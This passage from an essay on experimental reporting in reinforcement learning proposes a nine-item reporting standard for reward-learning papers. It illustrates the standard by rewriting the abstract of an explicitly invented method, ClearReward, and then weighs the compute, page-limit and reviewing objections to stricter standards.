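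*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) counted reporting practices more systematically in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn together. It added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to an existing database. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and 31% gave a measure of spread, compared with 33.8% in earlier years. With so few papers, the 12-point fall could easily be chance, but there is no sign of improvement, even though NeurIPS, one of the conferences in the sample, had introduced its checklist in 2021.

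Tuning was no better documented, as many papers still did not explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*). None of these sources reports how many papers justify their choice of tasks, but Voelcker and colleagues believe that few do and that researchers lack even a shared vocabulary for doing so.

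### A short standard for reward learning

Reward learning needs some items that the general guides leave out. The list below gives nine, each with a failure it would have exposed.

| What to report | A failure it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Exact version of each task and what ends an episode | MBPO did at least as well as SAC on Gym's Hopper but earned nothing on DeepMind's |
| Discount factors for training and for scoring | Algorithms trained at 0.99 seemed unable to swim, but scored above 300 at 0.9999 |
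| Reason for each task | Eight reward formulas did equally well on HalfCheetah, where episodes cannot end early, so it could not show that the formula matters |
| Tasks tried and dropped | Three subsets of the same collection of datasets each put a different algorithm first |
| Scores with uninformative rewards | A constant reward beat the learned one on hopper-medium |
| Every task's result beside the summary | TRPO had the lowest average raw score of four algorithms but was the best on three of four robots |
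| Tuning procedure for every method | Picking the best of eight settings accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead |
| Source of the demonstrations or preferences | ACT beat DT easily on human data for the door task but not on data from a trained policy |
| Class of tasks that the claim covers | Exploration methods developed on a few hard Atari games did worse than random exploration on the full suite |

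Reporting these facts does not correct an experiment. If a paper reports training on Swimmer with a discount factor of 0.99, its Swimmer results are still poor, but readers know to distrust them.

The tuning entry should include the seeds. Eimer and colleagues used an automatic tool called DEHB to tune PPO on Acrobot, a small task where lower scores are better. When DEHB evaluated each setting on only one seed, the chosen settings scored about 71 during tuning but about 341 on new seeds. A paper that reports its own method's scores on the tuning seeds and other methods' scores on new seeds could therefore show a large lead even if the methods were identical.

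The list of tasks "tried and dropped" should include any task on which the authors ran their method during development, even with one seed. They may have good reasons for dropping a task, such as a bug in the simulator, and can give them in one line. Authors who cannot name the class of tasks their claim covers can say that it covers only the tasks in the paper.

### Rewriting an abstract

Suppose a paper has this abstract:

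> We introduce ClearReward, a method for learning rewards from demonstrations. It outperforms AIRL by 10% on average across standard locomotion tasks, doing better on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but worse on Swimmer. These results show that ClearReward recovers better rewards and generalises across continuous control.

The method and its results are invented. In filling in the nine items, the researchers disclose that they also tried Hopper and dropped it because training was unstable. The table gives normalised scores, each averaged over ten seeds. The 95% interval for the difference between ClearReward and AIRL excludes zero on every task.

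| Task | ClearReward | AIRL | Constant reward of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-v5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d-v5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Swimmer-v5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Hopper-v5 (dropped) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

ClearReward averages 0.75 over the three published tasks and AIRL averages 0.68, which gives the 10% lead reported in the abstract. Including Hopper changes the averages to 0.675 and 0.65 and reduces the lead to 4%. ClearReward scores higher than AIRL on only two of the four robots, and lower on the others, so the paper should drop the claim that it "generalises across continuous control". The paper should also drop "recovers better rewards", because the scores measure policies and nobody trained a new policy on the frozen reward.

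The constant reward provides a baseline for Walker2d and Hopper: the score an agent gets for staying upright. ClearReward scores far above this baseline on Walker2d but only 0.10 above it on Hopper, so the learned reward added little on Hopper.

The proposed method's loss on Swimmer is harder to interpret because training used a discount factor of 0.99, and the loss might disappear at 0.9999. Any test of this should rerun both methods and report the old scores next to the new ones. Changing the discount factor only where the proposed method lost, and only for that method, would be another way of picking results.

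An abstract that fits the evidence would read:

> We introduce ClearReward, a method for learning rewards from demonstrations. We compared it with AIRL on four simulated robots, using ten demonstrations per task from trained policies and 25 tuning trials per method and task. Policies trained with ClearReward earned higher true returns than those trained with AIRL on HalfCheetah-v5 (0.90 of the expert's score against 0.75) and Walker2d-v5 (0.85 against 0.60), but lower returns on Swimmer-v5 (0.50 against 0.70) and Hopper-v5 (0.45 against 0.55). Policies trained with a constant reward scored 0.30 on Walker2d and 0.35 on Hopper. We trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which may have affected the Swimmer results. Our experiments do not show which method is better on other robots.

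This claim is more than twice as long and much less impressive, but it lets readers look for a pattern in the results. ClearReward won on the two robots with six controlled joints and lost on those with two and three. This might be a coincidence, and the authors noticed it only after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis, not a finding. They could test it by predicting a win on Ant, which has eight joints, before running the experiment.

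### Costs and objections

Computing time is the most common objection to stricter standards. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable confidence intervals for comparisons like theirs would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing as usual. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning post-training, gives a similar picture. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, the usual formula for the number of seeds per method is about

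n = 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. With σ at 5 percentage points, as in the paper's own experiments, a gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds, a gain of 3 points needs 44 and a gain of 2 points needs 99. Almost nobody runs that many.

Large differences take fewer seeds to detect. In the *CRAX* experiments, going from two seeds to three cut the average width of the confidence interval by more than half, and going to five nearly halved it again. Further seeds helped much less on most tasks. Even with ten seeds, the intervals on the hardest tasks were about six times as wide as on the easiest, so it makes sense to run extra seeds on the tasks where results vary most.

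Most of the nine items require no computing, but the check with uninformative rewards does. Tuning ClearReward and AIRL took 200 runs, and testing them and the true reward on four robots with ten seeds took another 120. Testing the constant reward added 40 runs, or 12.5% more.

Better tuning doesn't have to take much compute either. For one algorithm that Eimer and colleagues studied, the original developers used 810 tuning runs. With 16 runs, the tuning method DEHB found settings that were slightly better on average. Researchers can also save runs by giving the two methods they are comparing the same starting conditions and comparing the results seed by seed, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests. If a meaningful experiment would still take too much compute, the guide recommends choosing a less demanding environment over running an incomplete experiment.

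Page limits are a weaker objection, because the NeurIPS checklist does not count towards the limit and a table with nine rows fits easily in an appendix. But the losses and the class of tasks belong in the abstract, since many people read only that.

A more serious worry is that authors will fill in any checklist without thinking. NeurIPS tells them that "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. Yet the completed checklist in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) includes a standard warning that a "no" on reproducibility "will not be perceived well by the reviewers", which gives authors a reason to answer "yes" whenever they can. Reviewers can be careless too. RLC reports that many technical reviews in 2024 were little more than one line saying the paper was correct, and that some of the worst came from people who had won reviewing awards elsewhere.

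Questions that ask for facts, such as the discount factor, are harder to answer thoughtlessly than yes-or-no questions. Software could check some of the answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial of such a tool at NeurIPS. But neither a reviewer nor a program can tell whether a list of dropped tasks is complete. If researchers published a dated plan before training, readers could compare the planned tasks with the reported ones.

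Authors may also fear that reviewers will reject narrow claims. NeurIPS acknowledges this fear and instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. However, under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers also consider whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work, and negative results must be surprising and important. A method with two wins and two losses may do badly on both criteria, although NeurIPS also values new insight into existing methods.

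Other venues may suit such a paper better. The journal TMLR first asks reviewers whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the claims. RLC discourages judgements about significance and considers even a single run sufficient for the right claim. We don't know how often reviewers punish narrow claims, but RLC lists "Not enough environments!" as an overused criticism, so it is unlikely to be rare. The ClearReward paper could improve its chances by testing its prediction about Ant, since an explanation of when the method wins is useful even to readers who will never use the method.
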